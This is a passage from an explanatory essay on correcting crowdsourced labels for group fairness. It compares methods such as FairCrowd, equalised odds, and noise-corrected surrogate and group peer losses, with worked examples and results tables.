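This works because the annotators make different mistakes, so a close vote suggests a possible error. When they all make the same mistakes, equalizing the base rates is not enough to correct the labels. In the earlier table with two accounts of the same labels, every annotator correctly called 50 of 100 comments toxic and wrongly called the same 15 harmless comments toxic. If the other group has 50 toxic comments in 100 and the annotators label them all correctly, a tolerance of zero requires FairCrowd to change 15 of the 65 "toxic" labels. It picks them at random because all 65 are unanimous. On average, 11.5 of the 15 changed labels were right, so the number of errors rises from 15 to about 23,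 even though both groups now have the same proportion of toxic labels.

Equal base rates are also a strong assumption. If an organisation knows that the base rates really differ by 0.20, it should aim for a gap of 0.20 instead of zero. A small change to FairCrowd would allow this, but Singer and colleagues do not test it.

The argument that true labels can be unfair applies to people but not to weather. Recorded reoffending rates depend partly on where police make arrests, so someone might reasonably reject labels that reproduce the recorded gap. Parity is then a decision about how to treat two groups, not an estimate of the truth, and it needs its own justification. Using a different cut-off for each race may also be illegal. For weather sensors, the only reason to want parity is that it might make the labels more accurate.

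### Equal error rates as a target

Equalised odds avoids the problem of real differences in base rates, but it requires estimates of the error rates in every item group. Goel and Faltings use a similar constraint when assigning tasks.

Equal error rates can also mean equally bad labels. If a vote of five sensors is right on 94% of dry recordings and 68% of rainy ones, and no better data are available, the only way to equalise the two accuracies is to make the dry labels worse, for example by flipping 29% of them at random. Nobody would want this for a railway, and it would not help the worse-off group in any other setting.

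Context-specific Bayesian weights may leave a gap between the groups, or even widen it, but they do not make one group's labels worse to match the other's. They are the better starting point when wrong labels are the main concern and the organisation can estimate each annotator's error rates in each context. The organisation can then use the remaining gap to decide where to spend money on more labels or better sensors.

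### Correcting during training

If the labels will only be used to train a model, an organisation can leave them as they are and change the training instead. One method is to require the model to have equal error rates in both groups, measured against the labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows that this can make the model less fair when one group's labels are noisier.

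Suppose two groups are identical except that annotators mislabelled some items in one of them. A model that treats the groups alike has the same true positive rate in both. But the rate measured against the labels looks lower in the noisy group, because some items labelled positive are really negative. Its two measured rates can be equal only if the model predicts positive equally often for truly positive and truly negative items, which makes it useless.

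Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this with census records, after flipping 30% of the women's labels at random. They trained one model without a fairness requirement and another required to have equal true positive rates for women and men. The requirement lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels had not been flipped.

A model can also look fair when it isn't. Suppose that half the items in each group are positive, and that one group's labels are clean while 20% of the other's are flipped in both directions. If the model's measured true positive rate is 70% and its measured false positive rate is 30% in both groups, those figures are correct for the clean group. In the noisy group the real rates are 83% and 17%, because many of the model's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels. Forcing the measured rates to match has kept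 the model from performing better in the clean group.

Wang and colleagues give a formula for this hidden gap, but one step in its derivation does not follow from their assumptions about noise. For a perfect model in a balanced group with 30% of labels flipped, the formula gives a true positive rate of 58% instead of 100%. Their general warning still holds, because the example above doesn't use the formula. But both of their remedies use it to set the fairness requirement, so the support for that part comes from experiments.

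The first remedy, a surrogate loss, changes how much the model pays for each wrong answer during training. Let m be the share of positive items in a group that have a negative label, and f the share of negative items that have a positive one. If ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the penalties the model's answer would receive if the true label were 1 or 0, the new penalties are

for a positive label: [(1 − f) ℓ(1) − m ℓ(0)] / (1 − m − f)
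for a negative label: [(1 − m) ℓ(0) − f ℓ(1)] / (1 − m − f)

Suppose that annotators miss 30% of the faults in rain and raise no false alarms. When the label is "fault", the model's penalty is 1.43 for answering "no fault" and −0.43 for answering "fault". When the label is "no fault", the penalty is the usual 1 for answering "fault" and 0 for answering "no fault". For a recording that contains a fault, the average penalty for answering "fault" is therefore 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or zero, and the average penalty for answering "no fault" is 0.7 × 1.43, or 1. Correct labels would have produced the same penalties, so the label errors cancel out over many recordings.

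The other remedy, group peer loss, needs less information. For each item, it subtracts a penalty calculated from a random pair that combines one item's features with another item's label from the same group. A model that has learned only how common each label is gains nothing from this comparison. The method then divides the result by 1 − m − f, so that a group with noisy labels doesn't count for less in training. The organisation needs only the value of 1 − m − f for each group, plus the base rates if positive and negative items are not equally common.

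For combined labels, both numbers can be calculated from the accuracy of the vote. With the five annotators whose accuracy falls in rain, the vote is wrong about 6% of the time in dry weather and 32% in rain, whichever label is true. The divisor is 0.88 in dry weather and 0.37 in rain, so without the correction the rainy recordings would have less than half the influence they should.

Wang and colleagues tested both remedies on public data after flipping labels at a different rate in each group. They estimated those rates by comparing the flipped labels with the predictions of a model trained on them. The table shows the equalised odds gap and the accuracy, in per cent, both measured against the original labels.

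| Data (number of groups) | No correction | Surrogate loss | Group peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2) | 8.4 / 76.1 | 1.4 / 76.0 | 1.7 / 75.1 |
| COMPAS, any arrest (4) | 12.9 / 53.7 | 2.5 / 58.8 | 1.4 / 57.6 |
| COMPAS, violent crime (4) | 7.2 / 52.2 | 7.8 / 55.4 | 0.7 / 52.7 |
| German credit (2) | 2.7 / 70.5 | 11.1 / 71.5 | 1.6 / 70.5 |
| Law students (2) | 2.7 / 90.2 | 2.0 / 89.9 | 0.6 / 90.3 |

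Group peer loss reduced the gap in every row, while the surrogate loss made it much wider on German credit, which has only 1,000 records. But a small gap can be easy to get. About 70% of the people in the German data have the same label, so a model that gave everyone that label would be about 70% accurate and have no gap.

Correcting for noise that isn't there does harm. When Wang and colleagues applied the surrogate loss to the census records without flipping any labels, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With group peer loss, accuracy fell to 81.2% and the gap rose to 3.8 points. An organisation should therefore have evidence of unequal noise before it uses either method.

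The flipped labels were also an easy test, because each label's chance of being wrong depended only on its group and its original value. Real annotators make more mistakes on particular kinds of item. If they all label harmless comments containing a certain word as toxic, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and comparing the labels with its predictions will not reveal these errors.

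Lazier and colleagues compared correction at the two stages by testing FairTD against two methods for training fair models on combined labels. FairTD often matched or beat the better of the two training methods, even under strict limits, and they recommend it as the more promising direction. But FairTD uses the crowd's votes on each item, while a trained model predicts from the item's features alone, so the comparison does not show which stage is better for a developer who needs a model for new items.

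The choice often depends on what the organisation knows in addition to the item groups.

| Method | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Post-TD | Combined labels |
| FairCrowd | A probability or vote share for each item |
| FairTD | Every annotator's labels |
| Context-specific Bayesian weights | Base rates, and each annotator's error rates in each group |
| Equalised odds | Error rates in each group |
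| Surrogate loss | Both error rates of the combined labels in each group |
| Group peer loss | The sum of those two error rates in each group, and base rates if the labels are unbalanced |

The first three corrections need only the crowd's existing labels, but they are likely to improve accuracy only if the base rates are similar. The others need error rates, and when annotators share a bias, those rates can be estimated only from independent evidence such as gold tasks.
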